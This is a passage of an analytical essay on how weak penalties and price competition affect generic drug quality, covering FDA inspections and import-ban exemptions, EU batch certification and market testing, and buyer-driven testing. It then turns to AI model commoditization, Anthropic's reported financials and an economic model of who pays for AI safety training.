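A plant with a tenth of the market is fairly easy to close, because nine equal rivals can replace its output if each makes 11 per cent more. If a plant has half the market and one rival has the rest, that rival must double its output. Many injectable drugs are closer to the second case. In testimony published by the Brookings Institution, Wosińska cites single plants that make 60 per cent of one-litre saline bags, half of all injectable morphine and half of the cancer drug carboplatin.

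Price competition helped create this concentration because a large plant can make each vial more cheaply. Wosińska calls this a "too important to fail" problem and compares the FDA to a traffic officer who gives speeding drivers warnings instead of fines. A manufacturer with a large enough share of the market can expect a warning. Low prices can therefore weaken deterrence in two ways, by leaving the manufacturer with little profit to lose and by making it too large for the FDA to punish.

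In 2008, contaminated heparin, a blood thinner, reached US patients from China. Someone had mixed in a cheaper substance that standard tests could not distinguish from heparin. Schulman and Kellermann link 238 US deaths to the contamination. Published counts differ, and theirs is probably near the upper end, because a report of a death after receiving heparin does not establish that the contaminant caused it. Also in 2008, GAO found that the FDA inspected relatively few foreign plants and, because of database errors, did not know how many it was supposed to oversee.

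The FDA then became stricter with foreign manufacturers, and shortages of more than 200 medicines followed. Schulman and Kellermann argue that these shortages led the agency to put avoiding shortages ahead of safety. The order of events does not prove that stricter enforcement caused the shortages, since falling prices may have caused some of them.

Research is divided on whether bad inspection results lead to shortages. GAO found in 2016 that the two were associated, according to Gies College of Business (2025). Using a more rigorous method, Wang, Ball and colleagues found in *Obligatory Responses to FDA Inspection Outcomes and Future Drug Shortages* that worse grades were followed by fewer shortages. A bad grade obliges managers to fix problems that might otherwise have stopped production later, so strict inspections could prevent more shortages than they cause.

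However, an average across many plants is weak evidence about the few that supply half the country. The FDA may also avoid giving those plants the worst grade, which would make bad grades look safer than they are.

### Exemptions from import bans

The FDA responded to this problem by banning factories but exempting some of their drugs. It did this for one Ranbaxy product in 2008, and later much more widely. The main account is *Threat in your medicine cabinet* (Cenziper, Rose and colleagues, 2025), part of a long investigation by the news organisation ProPublica.

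In 2022 three FDA inspectors arrived unannounced at a Sun Pharma plant in western India and spent two weeks there. They reported contamination and other deficiencies, and the FDA banned the plant's products from the US market but then exempted more than a dozen of them. ProPublica reported that inspectors returned in June 2025, eleven years after a first alarming inspection, and found much the same problems, including dirty equipment and impurities in injectable drugs. The FDA kept both the ban and the exemptions.

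More than 20 foreign factories have received such exemptions since 2013. ProPublica's *We Spent a Year Investigating How the FDA Let Risky Drugs* counts more than 150 exempted drugs or ingredients. A small group inside the FDA granted the exemptions to prevent shortages, and ProPublica found that the group overrode warnings from the agency's own inspectors.

The FDA and several former officials said they believed the exempted drugs were safe, and that the agency had required manufacturers to do extra quality checks. Intas, which also received exemptions, told ProPublica that outside experts oversaw its shipments and that it never sent some of the drugs because the FDA had found other suppliers. Exempting a drug can be the right decision, because a patient who needs chemotherapy this month may be much safer with a vial from a badly run factory than with none.

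However, the FDA had little way to know whether its decisions were right, because it did not routinely test the exempted drugs or actively track whether they harmed anyone. Thakur cites ProPublica's analysis of more than 600 complaints about exempted drugs from three factories. The complaints mention about 70 hospitalisations and nine deaths. They were a good reason to start testing the drugs, though they do not prove that the drugs caused the harm.

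Hospitals could have tested the drugs themselves or bought from other suppliers, but the FDA did not tell them which drugs it had exempted. A 2012 law required the agency to explain to Congress how it was dealing with shortages. According to ProPublica, the FDA first mentioned the exemptions in 2024, in one footnote of a 25-page report.

An exemption reduces the penalty for poor quality, but the company still loses its other US sales from that plant and has to pay for the extra checks. Even so, exemptions can greatly weaken deterrence. In the same example, if the FDA fully excuses half of the plants it catches in surprise visits, a cheating plant's yearly chance of losing its sales falls from 36 to 18 per cent, and the lowest price that keeps it honest rises from 1.06 to 1.11. If a plant is certain to be excused, no price is high enough to keep it honest. The plants most likely to be excused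 are those with the largest market shares, where poor quality would affect the most patients.

### US policy since 2025

In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would make more unannounced visits to foreign plants. Marty Makary, then its commissioner, said foreign companies had "enjoyed a double standard". The press release, *FDA Announces Expanded Use of Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities*, added that the agency could act against any company that delayed or refused an inspection.

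The change has been slower in practice. In written testimony in January 2026, eight months after the announcement, Gray still described foreign inspections as typically preannounced. The FDA made the announcement in a year of layoffs, and some of its inspectors told reporters that the cuts could make drugs from foreign factories less safe. Two estimated that the agency needed another 100 to 200 experienced investigators. GAO points out that the staffing problems began before the 2025 reorganisation, so reversing the layoffs would not solve them.

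Foreign inspections had not fully recovered from the pandemic by 2024. *Quick Fire* (2026), a consultancy's summary of a journal article, reports 833 inspections across ten foreign countries in 2019, 102 in 2021 and 674 in 2024.

Enforcement shows some signs of getting tougher. The trade site PharmaSource reports that the FDA was sending warning letters in early 2026 at roughly twice the previous year's weekly rate. It also reports that Makary resigned in May 2026 and that acting officials were running the agency and its drug centre, which makes it harder to predict whether the stricter approach will last.

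The FDA can partly make up for missed visits by requesting records and by using reports from regulators it trusts. RAPS reports that record requests led to eight of the thirteen warning letters sent to Chinese sites for fiscal 2024. Such requests are least effective against a company that invents its records, as Ranbaxy did. Foreign regulators' reports also have gaps. Thakur examined 60 reports on Indian plants that the European Medicines Agency published between 2009 and 2024. Only 16 concerned plants registered with the FDA, and none cited the data integrity violations that US inspectors often record.

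Most of these changes concern detection. Penalties have changed less, and Thakur knows of only one Indian drug company besides Ranbaxy that US authorities have fined for this kind of misconduct. That company paid $50 million for destroying records. Thakur wants prosecutors to charge companies that fabricate or destroy data. Gray adds that US authorities can hold a plant manager in Ohio personally liable much more easily than one in Gujarat, so the foreign manager would have less to fear even from a perfect inspection.

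## European batch certification and buyers who test before they buy

European law requires a named person in Europe to certify every batch of a drug before it goes on sale, so it does not rely only on inspections and the liability of distant plant managers. In the United States, a few large buyers have started to demand their own test results or sign long-term contracts with manufacturers they trust.

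### The Qualified Person

Any company that makes medicines in the EU or imports them into it needs a Qualified Person, an expert with specialised credentials who certifies each batch. *The EU Qualified Person* quotes the directive that creates this duty, which requires the Qualified Person to ensure that "each individual batch has been manufactured and checked" in line with the law, the drug's marketing authorisation and GMP.

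Suppose an Indian factory makes a batch of tablets for Germany. The factory's quality unit tests and approves the batch. The German importer then receives the production records, and a laboratory in the EU tests the tablets again. The Qualified Person reviews the records and both sets of results and, if everything is in order, signs the certificate required before anyone may sell the batch.

Because one person cannot check everything, the European Commission (2015) issued guidance, known as Annex 16, on how the work may be shared. It took effect in April 2016. According to *The new Annex 16 is coming into Force*, the Qualified Person must ensure a few things personally but can delegate the work for 21 other responsibilities, such as checking that the starting materials meet requirements. The Qualified Person may rely on other people's work only with "on-going assurance that this reliance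 is well founded".

The second round of tests applies only to drugs from countries that have no mutual recognition agreement with the EU. Under such an agreement, each side accepts the other's checks. GMP Publishing's *Certification of products manufactured outside the EU* lists agreements with Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United States, and a similar one with Israel. India and China, which make many of the cheapest generics, are not on the list, so importers have to re-test those drugs.

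In theory, this combination strongly discourages companies from selling faulty batches. Testing every batch makes detection almost certain for any fault the tests can reveal, which cuts the quality-assuring price in the earlier example from 1.40 to 1.02. Personal responsibility also changes who bears the penalty. A company keeps the revenue from selling a doubtful batch, but the Qualified Person gets little of that money and could lose their career. In testimony published by the Brookings Institution, Wosińska says that current and former Qualified Persons confirmed they were unwilling to approve batches they doubted. This is weak evidence because few people would admit to signing under pressure.

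Wosińska wants the United States to copy the European system, with a US-based certifier for every importer and targeted tests on imported drugs. US food safety law already requires food importers to designate a qualified individual. The FDA's existing reforms mostly raise the chance of detection, but a certifier requirement would also give the agency someone in the United States to hold accountable.

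### Where certification can fail

The importer chooses and pays the Qualified Person, who therefore has the same conflict of interest as an auditor hired by the company under audit. The threat of punishment has to outweigh the incentive to please the importer, and there is little published evidence on how often authorities punish Qualified Persons.

The samples are another weak point, because the importer may use ones that the manufacturer took before shipping. A dishonest manufacturer could pick good tablets for the laboratory and ship worse ones. FDAnews reports that the guidance requires importers to compare such samples with others taken after arrival, and to repeat the comparison periodically. *Annex 16 QP certification and batch release frequently asked questions part 1* (2017), an inspector's post on the blog of the MHRA, the UK medicines regulator, likens this to how a company assesses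 a new supplier. If an importer has a one-in-ten chance of taking its own samples from any given batch, and these always expose the cheating, a manufacturer that cheats on every batch has a 65 per cent chance of being caught within ten batches.

Re-testing also misses whatever the approved tests do not measure. In 2021 companies recalled sartan blood pressure drugs in Canada, the United Kingdom and Europe because they contained azido impurities, which can cause mutations, though the European batches should all have had a Qualified Person's certificate. A test on arrival would be unlikely to expose invented shelf-life data like Ranbaxy's, because the tablets would still be fresh.

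### Official laboratories that test drugs on sale

Europe also has a check that does not depend on the importer. A network of official laboratories, coordinated by the European Directorate for the Quality of Medicines & HealthCare (EDQM), takes medicines from the distribution chain and tests them. The network includes laboratories in 34 European countries and seven others.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs one part of the programme, for drugs with a single authorisation covering the whole EU. EMA's *20 years of Sampling and Testing of Centrally Authorised Products* describes the procedure. Officials choose products by risk, considering how complex a drug is to make, how many patients take it and what earlier inspections found. Inspectors in three countries usually each sample one batch, as close to the patient as they can, but most samples come from wholesalers or company warehouses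 because pharmacies rarely hold enough packs. One laboratory tests each conventional chemical drug, and two test each biological drug because test results for biologicals vary more.

The company knows about the tests, since it has to supply reference material and replace the packs. This knowledge matters less than notice of a factory inspection, because the company has already made the batch and often shipped it.

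Between 1998 and 2017 the programme tested more than 700 products, and four batch recalls followed. Two involved generics, which made up only 64 of the 778 products tested (counting repeats). Two recalls are far too few to show that generics are worse, but one shows that testing can catch problems that certification misses. In 2017 a laboratory found an unknown impurity in a certified batch of generic zoledronic acid, a bone drug, that was already on the market. The investigation revealed GMP violations at the factory, including cross-contamination, that affected several products.

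Most ordinary generics reach the market through national regulators, and a separate programme covers products authorised in several countries. EDQM's *Quality & use of medicines* reports that the programme completed about 1,300 tests of products in 2023, 15 per cent of them veterinary. In 3.4 per cent, or about 44 cases, at least one result fell outside the approved limits. At that rate, the FDA's study of 252 tablet and capsule samples would have produced eight or nine failures instead of none. The difference doesn't mean European drugs are worse, because the FDA ran only two kinds of test on each sample, while the European laboratories can also look for impurities and other faults.

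In Europe, an official laboratory reviews and tests every batch of vaccines and medicines made from human blood before release, rather than relying on samples from the market. This came to about 11,900 batches in 2023. Doing the same for every batch of generic tablets would be extremely expensive.

The Danish Medicines Agency found some kind of non-compliance in 61.8 per cent of its controls in 2025, according to its *Annual OMCL Report 2025* (2026). Most of the problems concerned labelling, and paperwork was the second most common category. None of the problems came from the laboratory analyses.

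### Whether any of this makes European drugs better

The published figures show that European authorities find bad drugs and badly run factories, but they are weak evidence that the system prevents either. EMA's *Key figures in 2025* counts 553 reports of suspected defects in centrally authorised medicines, the most in recent years. The agency confirmed 167 of them, and companies recalled batches of 11 products. None of the defects was classed as life-threatening. More reports could mean worse drugs or more vigilant companies, and the figures leave out most cheap generics because those are not centrally authorised.

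After an inspection, European authorities issue either a certificate of compliance or a statement of non-compliance, which bars the plant's medicines from the EU. These are the totals for 2021 to 2025:

| Location of plant | Certificates | Non-compliance statements | Statements as share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 451 | 15 | 3.2% |
| China | 185 | 2 | 1.1% |
| United States | 650 | 0 | 0% |
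| European Economic Area | 9,049 | 20 | 0.2% |
| Elsewhere | 712 | 8 | 1.1% |

By comparison, about 11 per cent of the FDA's foreign inspections between 2018 and 2020 ended in its worst grade. European inspectors may be more lenient, or the plants that supply Europe may be better. The difference may also come from the definitions, since a plant with the FDA's worst grade can often keep exporting. Thakur found that a set of European reports on Indian plants cited no data integrity violations, which is some reason to suspect that European inspectors miss violations.

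The same Indian factories often supply both Europe and the United States, so a better test would be to buy the same company's tablets in both markets and compare them. If certification works, the European tablets should be more consistent and contain fewer impurities. Even if they are better, manufacturers might just be sending their best batches to Europe, leaving patients elsewhere with worse ones.

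Europe has had drug shortages despite certification. In November 2026 the European Parliament gave final approval to a reform of medicines law that includes measures against shortages. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs* (2026), authorities will monitor shortages and coordinate their responses, and EU countries will be able to require companies to supply enough of a drug to meet patients' needs. *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation* notes that the reform does not explicitly address GMP. European regulators also face the FDA's dilemma over important products. When a Danish control raises the question of a recall, officials consider both the fault and the security of supply.

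### Buyers that demand test results

Most US pharmacies and hospitals gain by buying the cheapest version of a drug. Kaiser Permanente also has a financial reason to consider quality, because it both insures and treats its members and so pays for the hospital stay if a bad drug makes one of them ill. In the article attached to Clark-Joseph's testimony, Schulman and Kellermann say that Kaiser refuses to buy certain generics unless a laboratory of its choice has certified them. Clark-Joseph, whose company Valisure sells such testing, puts Kaiser's share of the US drug market at several per cent and argues that its purchasing proves the method works at scale. Kaiser's purchasing does show that a large buyer can find suppliers willing to accept the condition, but the testimony has no data on whether Kaiser's patients are healthier as a result.

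A single careful buyer also does little for other buyers if it keeps its test results private. In the earlier example, a price of 1.02 is enough to deter cheating if all customers learn of it after one period. Suppose instead that only customers who account for a tenth of sales run tests, and the others never find out. A seller that cheats then loses only a tenth of its business, so the price would have to be 3.00 to deter it. If the customers who test account for half of sales, the price would have to be 1.24. A manufacturer could also send its best batches to Kaiser and its worst ones to customers who don't test.

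Publishing the results would fix much of this, and the US military's project with Valisure could lead to something close to that. The project assigns red, yellow and green scores to the product codes that all US buyers use, and Kaiser already uses the data. In June 2026 Clark-Joseph told senators that Representatives Rich McCormick, a Republican, and Rosa DeLauro, a Democrat, were about to introduce the Transparency and Quality in Pharmaceuticals Act. The bill would bring the scores into military purchasing, which now favours the lowest-priced product that meets the technical requirements.

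The bill would also make the military consider where a drug was made. This is harder to justify, because once a buyer has test results for a supplier, the supplier's country adds much less information about quality. Location is more useful as a measure of the risk that a war or an export ban will cut off supply.

Critics worry that avoiding low-scoring suppliers could cause shortages and raise prices. Clark-Joseph replies that after the sartan recalls, buyers found other versions without an unusual rise in price. That is decent evidence for drugs with many manufacturers, but little evidence for an injectable with two, one of which has a red rating. The military could probably switch suppliers without much trouble because it buys only a small share of the country's drugs, but if every buyer did the same, the remaining manufacturers would need time to expand.

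Civica, a not-for-profit company that supplies its member hospitals, relies on contracts more than on tests. It vets manufacturers rigorously and then pays them a sustainable price under long-term contracts. This is close to the arrangement implied by Klein and Leffler's theory, since the manufacturer has profitable future sales to lose and knows how much it will sell. Schulman and Kellermann want more hospitals to buy this way. (Schulman has been an unpaid member of Civica's advisory board.) Wosińska also thinks well of the model, but neither source gives figures for how often Civica's drugs fail tests or run short compared with other hospitals' drugs.

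### Star ratings on the label

A committee of the US National Academies recommended in 2022 that the FDA require drug labels to show the country of manufacture and a measure of quality. The FDA already has data for such a measure, because it scores plants for risk when deciding which to inspect.

Sebastián Villa and colleagues tested the idea in a 2025 working paper, *Generic Drug Transparency*. Ball, a co-author who also sat on the National Academies committee, described the results to senators. Several thousand people, including pharmacists, chose between generic drugs made in the United States, Canada, China and India. When they saw only the country, they strongly preferred US drugs to Chinese and Indian ones and slightly preferred them to Canadian ones. Once the researchers added a quality rating of up to five stars, participants cared more about the stars than the country, and preferred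 a five-star Indian or Chinese drug to a three-star US or Canadian one. They again preferred the US and Canadian versions when every drug had five stars.

The experiment is good evidence that a rating could overcome prejudice about where a drug comes from. It also suggests that labeling drugs with only their country of origin would be a mistake, since people would judge quality by country and avoid drugs from good Indian factories. But the participants were choosing on a screen, where every version was available.

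A pharmacy usually stocks only one version of a drug, so the patient can take that one or go without. Wosińska points out that insurers pay the pharmacy the same amount whatever the rating, while a special order takes time and paperwork and may leave it with unsold stock. Someone who sees two stars on a bottle of blood pressure tablets may well stop taking them, and an untreated condition is probably more dangerous than a mediocre tablet. Wosińska therefore thinks ratings for patients could do harm unless insurers first change how they pay pharmacies.

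Ball's partial answer is that organisations such as AARP, the large association for older Americans, could use the ratings to pressure buyers. That seems more realistic than expecting patients to shop around, but a published list would be enough for it, without a label on the bottle.

### Ratings for hospitals, and money to act on them

Hospitals and buying groups can choose between manufacturers, so ratings could be more useful to them. In 2012 Wosińska and the FDA's Janet Woodcock proposed letting buyers see how reliable each manufacturer was. The idea grew into the FDA's Quality Management Maturity programme. An ordinary inspection checks whether a plant meets the legal minimum, whereas a maturity assessment rates how well its management prevents problems. The Healthcare Industry Resilience Collaborative (an industry group) and US Pharmacopeia (which sets drug standards) have similar projects.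 All three were still early or pilot schemes when Wosińska described them in October 2025.

Wosińska doubts that information will be enough even here, because hospitals still want the lowest price and nobody penalises them for running out of a drug.

In May 2024, the Senate Finance Committee proposed to change that for generic sterile injectables. Medicare would pay a bonus to hospitals and doctors who bought from manufacturers with more reliable supply chains. To qualify, buyers would have to sign contracts of at least three years, commit to buying meaningful quantities and arrange a backup manufacturer. For example, if a reliable manufacturer charges $3.60 for a vial that costs $3.00 elsewhere, a 70-cent bonus would make the reliable manufacturer's vial 10 cents cheaper for the hospital.

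The proposal would also abolish Medicaid's inflation penalty on generic manufacturers. The same penalty holds down prices under 340B, a federal discount programme in which about half of hospitals take part. Suppose better quality control costs 60 cents a vial. If half the buyers are protected from price rises, the manufacturer has to charge the other half $1.20 more. A 70-cent bonus would no longer cover the increase, and those hospitals would go back to buying the cheaper vial. Hospitals object that losing the protection would hurt their finances. Wosińska replies that the losses would be small compared with what they earn from 340B discounts on brand-name drugs.

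Somebody also has to decide which manufacturers count as reliable. Wosińska suggests avoiding that decision by paying the bonus only if the drug arrives and meets its specification. A hospital can easily see whether a vial has arrived but not whether it contains the right dose, so without testing the bonus would reward steady supply much more than quality. The proposal also leaves out tablets and capsules, which make up most of what patients take.

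### Ranking the measures

No measure here has the kind of evidence that a new drug would need. They can still be ranked by how much is known about whether they work, from strongest to weakest:

| Measure | Best evidence for it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Official laboratories | Found about 44 failures in a year and exposed contamination at a factory | Whether manufacturers take more care because of them |
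| Buyers who require tests | Tests find differences between suppliers at similar prices | Whether patients do better |
| Qualified Person and import re-testing | Long use across the EU, and a sound mechanism | A comparison with similar drugs sold without it |
| Bonuses for reliable supply | Past changes in Medicare payments appear to have affected shortages | Nobody has tried the bonus |
| Long-term contracts with vetted manufacturers | Civica and its hospitals use them | Rates of defects and shortages |
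| Quality maturity ratings | Pilot schemes | Whether buyers would pay more for a high rating |
| Star ratings for patients | An experiment with hypothetical choices | How patients could act on them |

If the measures were ranked by potential instead of evidence, certification by a Qualified Person might come first, because it covers every batch and raises both the chance of detection and the penalty. Official laboratories rank higher on evidence partly because their successes are easy to count. Failed samples appear in an annual report, but a batch that a Qualified Person refuses to sign may never appear in any public record.

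## How far AI models have become a commodity, and who still has reason to pay for safety

Whether AI needs any of the measures that protect drug quality depends partly on how far models have become a commodity. Model prices have fallen much faster than generic drug prices, but many buyers still choose expensive models over cheap ones. Anthropic, a leading developer that has published detailed accounts, also attributes its shrinking margin more to the high cost of computing than to price cuts.

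### How far prices have fallen

Companies mostly buy AI by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Sellers quote a price per million tokens, usually a lower one for the text a customer sends and a higher one for the text the model writes. For *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues collected prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers can reach hundreds of models, and checked many of their findings against data from Microsoft's cloud service. (Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or Amazon, which both sell access to models.)

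By one estimate, an ability that only the best models had in 2023 cost about a thousandth as much by late 2025. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tracked the price of reaching a given score on standard tests and estimated that it fell by a factor of five to ten each year, or 125 to 1,000 over three years. By comparison, US generic drug prices took nine years to fall by a factor of five.

Competition grew quickly over the same period. Between January and December 2025, the number of models on sale rose from 253 to 651 and the number of hosts from 27 to 90. Some open-weight models had more than 20 hosts each. Open-weight models cost about 90 per cent less than closed models with similar test scores. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis repeated this figure in the 2026 version of the study in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*.

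### Why a lower price need not mean a thinner margin

Suppose a million tokens cost $10 to produce and sell for $15. If better chips and software then cut the cost to 1 cent and the price to 1.5 cents, the price falls a thousandfold, but the seller still keeps a third of every sale. A drug tablet, by contrast, costs roughly as much to make after its patent expires as before, so most of the fall in price comes out of the margin.

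Much of the fall in AI prices is probably of the first kind. The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) explains that a host reads a model's weights from memory once and uses them to answer many customers at the same time, so the cost of each answer depends on how busy the machines are. If a seller cuts its price without better hardware or busier machines, the cut comes out of its margin. An outsider who sees only the new price can't tell whether the seller has become more efficient or is selling at a loss.

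The 90 per cent discount on open-weight models also partly reflects lower costs. A closed model's price has to help pay for its training, while a company hosting an open-weight model gets the weights free, much as a generic manufacturer relies on the inventor's clinical trials. But margins are likely to be thin, because 20 hosts sell the same weights. Demirer and colleagues note that some hosts offer popular open-weight models at steep discounts or even free.

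Quality control in a drug factory also differs from safety work on a model in that GMP adds to the cost of every batch, whereas a developer does most of its testing and safety training once per model. If a developer spends $100 million on safeguards and sells 100 trillion tokens, the safeguards add $1 to the cost of each million tokens. If it sells 10,000 trillion, they add 1 cent. A developer that sells enough tokens can therefore fund a large safety budget even at a low price per token.

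Rapid turnover makes this harder. Demirer and colleagues found that the leading model on OpenRouter usually stayed on top for only a few months, and that none of the ten most popular models at the end of their study had existed ten months earlier. A developer has to recover its spending on each model quickly, then repeat at least some of the testing for the next one.

### Buyers who still pay more

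Buyers don't seem to see models with similar test scores as interchangeable. If they did, the cheap open-weight ones would have most of the market, but their share of tokens on OpenRouter stayed below 30 per cent and fell after August 2025. Their share of spending must be much smaller. If their tokens cost a tenth as much as other models' on average, 30 per cent of tokens would account for about 4 per cent of spending.

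The average price buyers paid per token also stayed roughly constant while the price of any given ability fell sharply, because buyers spent the savings on better models. Programmers mostly chose models close to the best available, but people who wanted translation or role-play used much weaker ones. Commoditization has probably gone furthest in these less demanding uses, where several cheap models are good enough.

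Even hosts that sell the same model don't compete on price alone. In a fully commoditized market, a host that undercut its rivals would win nearly all their customers. Demirer and colleagues estimated that a host with a 10 per cent lower price sold only slightly more than 10 per cent more tokens. This preliminary estimate relies on daily price changes, so it misses customers who take months to switch, and it could be distorted if hosts change their prices in response to demand. But customers evidently also care about things such as speed, outages and perhaps how well each host runs the model.

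Many companies stay with one supplier out of habit or convenience. The share of companies that used more than one model in a given month rose from about 25 per cent in mid-2023 to 50 per cent in mid-2025, but most of these companies still did over 90 per cent of their work on a single model. When Anthropic released a new version of its mid-priced model, Sonnet, its customers came mainly from older versions of Sonnet.

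This loyalty has limits. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share on OpenRouter at some point in 2025. Business customers have also become more careful about cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called corporate concern about AI costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

The OpenRouter figures have two weaknesses. The marketplace makes switching unusually easy, so it may attract customers who care more about price than a typical large company does. The figures also end in December 2025, and open-weight models have improved since, so their share could be higher now. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, reports that the coding company Cursor built its own model on an open-weight one from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and that Moonshot released a much larger model,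 Kimi K3, in July 2026.

### Margins at the leading developers

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026 and added its third-quarter results in November. At first sight the accounts look terrible. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports a loss of $80 billion for the first half of the year under standard accounting rules. Nearly all of it came from revaluing notes that investors can convert into shares, which cost the company no cash. The results from running the business were much better:

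| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Spending on computing and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of that spending | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

The adjusted margin leaves out stock-based pay and, in the third quarter, about $2 billion in charges for matching charitable donations, so it stayed positive while the company recorded an operating loss.

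According to Sacra, Anthropic attributed the lower margin mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. Price competition had a smaller effect. Cheaper new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. If customers had bought the same amount at the old prices, the adjusted margin would have been about 18 per cent instead of 15. But they might have bought less at those prices, so the price cuts probably cost Anthropic less than this.

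None of these figures shows what Anthropic earns from answering customers' requests alone, because computing costs include training and research. The research group Epoch AI cites press reports that the company's gross margin was 40 per cent in 2025, meaning it spent about 60 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers. It also spent $4.1 billion on training, nearly as much as its revenue of $4.5 billion.

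OpenAI's losses have been larger. A newsletter post, *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors, cites reported accounts in which OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion, or $2.60 for every dollar of revenue. But a company that loses money by investing heavily in its next model is in a different position from a generic manufacturer whose customers will pay only 5 per cent more than a tablet costs to make.

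Anthropic has a lot to lose by the standard of the quality-assuring price, which depends on future profits. Tully expected investors to value the company at $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion, which makes sense only if they expect very large profits later. A scandal that drove customers away would destroy much of that value.

Anthropic has also committed to buy or lease about $895 billion of computing and other infrastructure, although its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Of that, $69.8 billion falls due in the year after September 2026, slightly more than the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it is in no immediate trouble. But if sales fell sharply, it couldn't cancel most of these contracts, and safety staff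 would be one of the few large costs it could cut quickly.

Anthropic's accounts reveal little about the hosts of open-weight models, where price competition is strongest and margins are probably thinnest.

### What companies disclose about safety spending

The most direct test would be whether developers spend less on safety as their prices fall. Companies do not appear to publish their total safety spending, and the percentages in circulation are mostly guesses. Safety spending would also be hard to define. Teaching a model to follow instructions accurately makes it both safer and more useful, so a developer could count that work as safety or as ordinary product development.

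Anthropic has warned of a related cost, that enforcing its rules more tightly could slow its growth. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports that customers who had violated its usage policies or commercial terms brought in 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue. Over the first nine months of 2026, that share of revenue was between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, compared with an adjusted operating profit of about $4.2 billion.

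This overstates the cost of enforcing safety rules. Some of the customers broke commercial terms that may have had nothing to do with safety, and a company that turns a customer away also saves the cost of serving it. But a company that enforces its rules still gives up sales that a less scrupulous rival could take, much as a strict emissions tester loses motorists to a lenient one.

Anthropic has legal reasons to accept some of that cost. It is a public benefit corporation, and according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company generally elects most of the board. These arrangements let managers spend on safety but don't set a minimum. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in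 *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company is "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety". The downplaying may be a pitch to investors rather than a change of policy.

According to Sacra, the prospectus also warns that liabilities from a catastrophe could exceed the company's insurance. This is Shavell's judgment-proof problem on a very large scale, although Anthropic could pay for a far bigger accident than a small host could.

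### A model of who pays

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), Tsoy uses a mathematical model to work out who would pay for safety if everyone cared only about profit. Tsoy assumes that one provider sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to run a chatbot. The chatbot saves the agencies money, but it sometimes gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation or gets it fined.

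Both sides can reduce these accidents with more safety training. The provider's training helps every firm, and a firm's own training helps only that firm. The provider chooses how much to do and then negotiates a fee with each firm separately. The firms decide how much training to add, and finally they choose how much to sell. For each firm, the cost of one unit of output is

c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β.

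Here a is the cost that remains however well the firm trains the model, and b is the accident cost that training can reduce. k is the firm's own training and n is the provider's. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general training carries over to the firm's task, and β measures how quickly accidents fall with training. If β is 1, doubling effective training halves the avoidable accident cost.

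A firm keeps adding training until the last unit costs as much as it saves. This happens when the total, k + n^ρ, reaches

(βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)),

where λ is the price of a unit of training and A measures how much profit the firm loses when its unit cost rises. If the provider has already done more than this, the firm adds nothing. With β equal to 1, doubling the accident cost b raises the level the firm wants by about 41 per cent.

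Tsoy found that competing firms generally invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals. Taking customers doesn't raise the industry's total profit, because the rivals lose what the agency gains. If the agencies could coordinate, they would all spend less on safety.

But more competition does not always mean more safety. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to firms with very similar products (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical). It assumes that β equals 1 and that the provider does too little training to affect the firms' totals. It sets the level that two competing firms would choose at 100.

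| Number of competing firms | Safety training each firm wants | Level that would maximise industry profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 77 |
| 5 | 80 | 42 |
| 10 | 62 | 24 |

With ten firms, rivalry leads each to want more than two and a half times the safety spending that would suit the industry as a whole. But each wants 38 per cent less than it would with a single rival, because it sells less as competitors arrive and so has fewer sales over which to recover the cost of training.

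In one respect, however, the provider has more reason to train its model as it gains customers, because the training helps all of them at once. With enough customers, it may do so much training that the firms add none of their own.

A provider may still invest too little in safety, because it captures only part of the benefit. Suppose extra training would cost the provider $6 million and save its customers $10 million in total. If the two sides have equal bargaining power and the customers pay a flat subscription, the provider can raise its total fees by only $5 million, so it doesn't do the training. Together, the customers would willingly pay the full $6 million, but each negotiates alone and hopes to benefit from what the others pay.

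Charging by the token makes this worse. A fee on each token raises the customer's cost of selling one more unit, which puts it at a disadvantage to its rivals. With five firms as similar as those in the table, each dollar of token fees costs the customer about $1.41 in profit, so it resists the fees more strongly. The provider would then recover about $3.5 million of the $10 million instead of $5 million. Anthropic earned 79 per cent of its revenue from usage-based charges in the first nine months of 2026.

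In the model, a legal minimum standard never reduces safety training, although a very strict one could lead firms to stop using AI or drive the provider out of the market. This result assumes perfect enforcement, and the record of drug inspections gives reason to doubt that assumption.

### Several providers, open weights and liability

The main model has a single provider, which is a serious limitation for a question about commoditization. In an appendix, Tsoy sketches what happens when there are several. Customers can threaten to leave, so fees fall, but the amount of safety training stays the same. This is because a provider bases extra training on how much more it could charge for a safer model, and competition lowers the whole fee without changing that difference.

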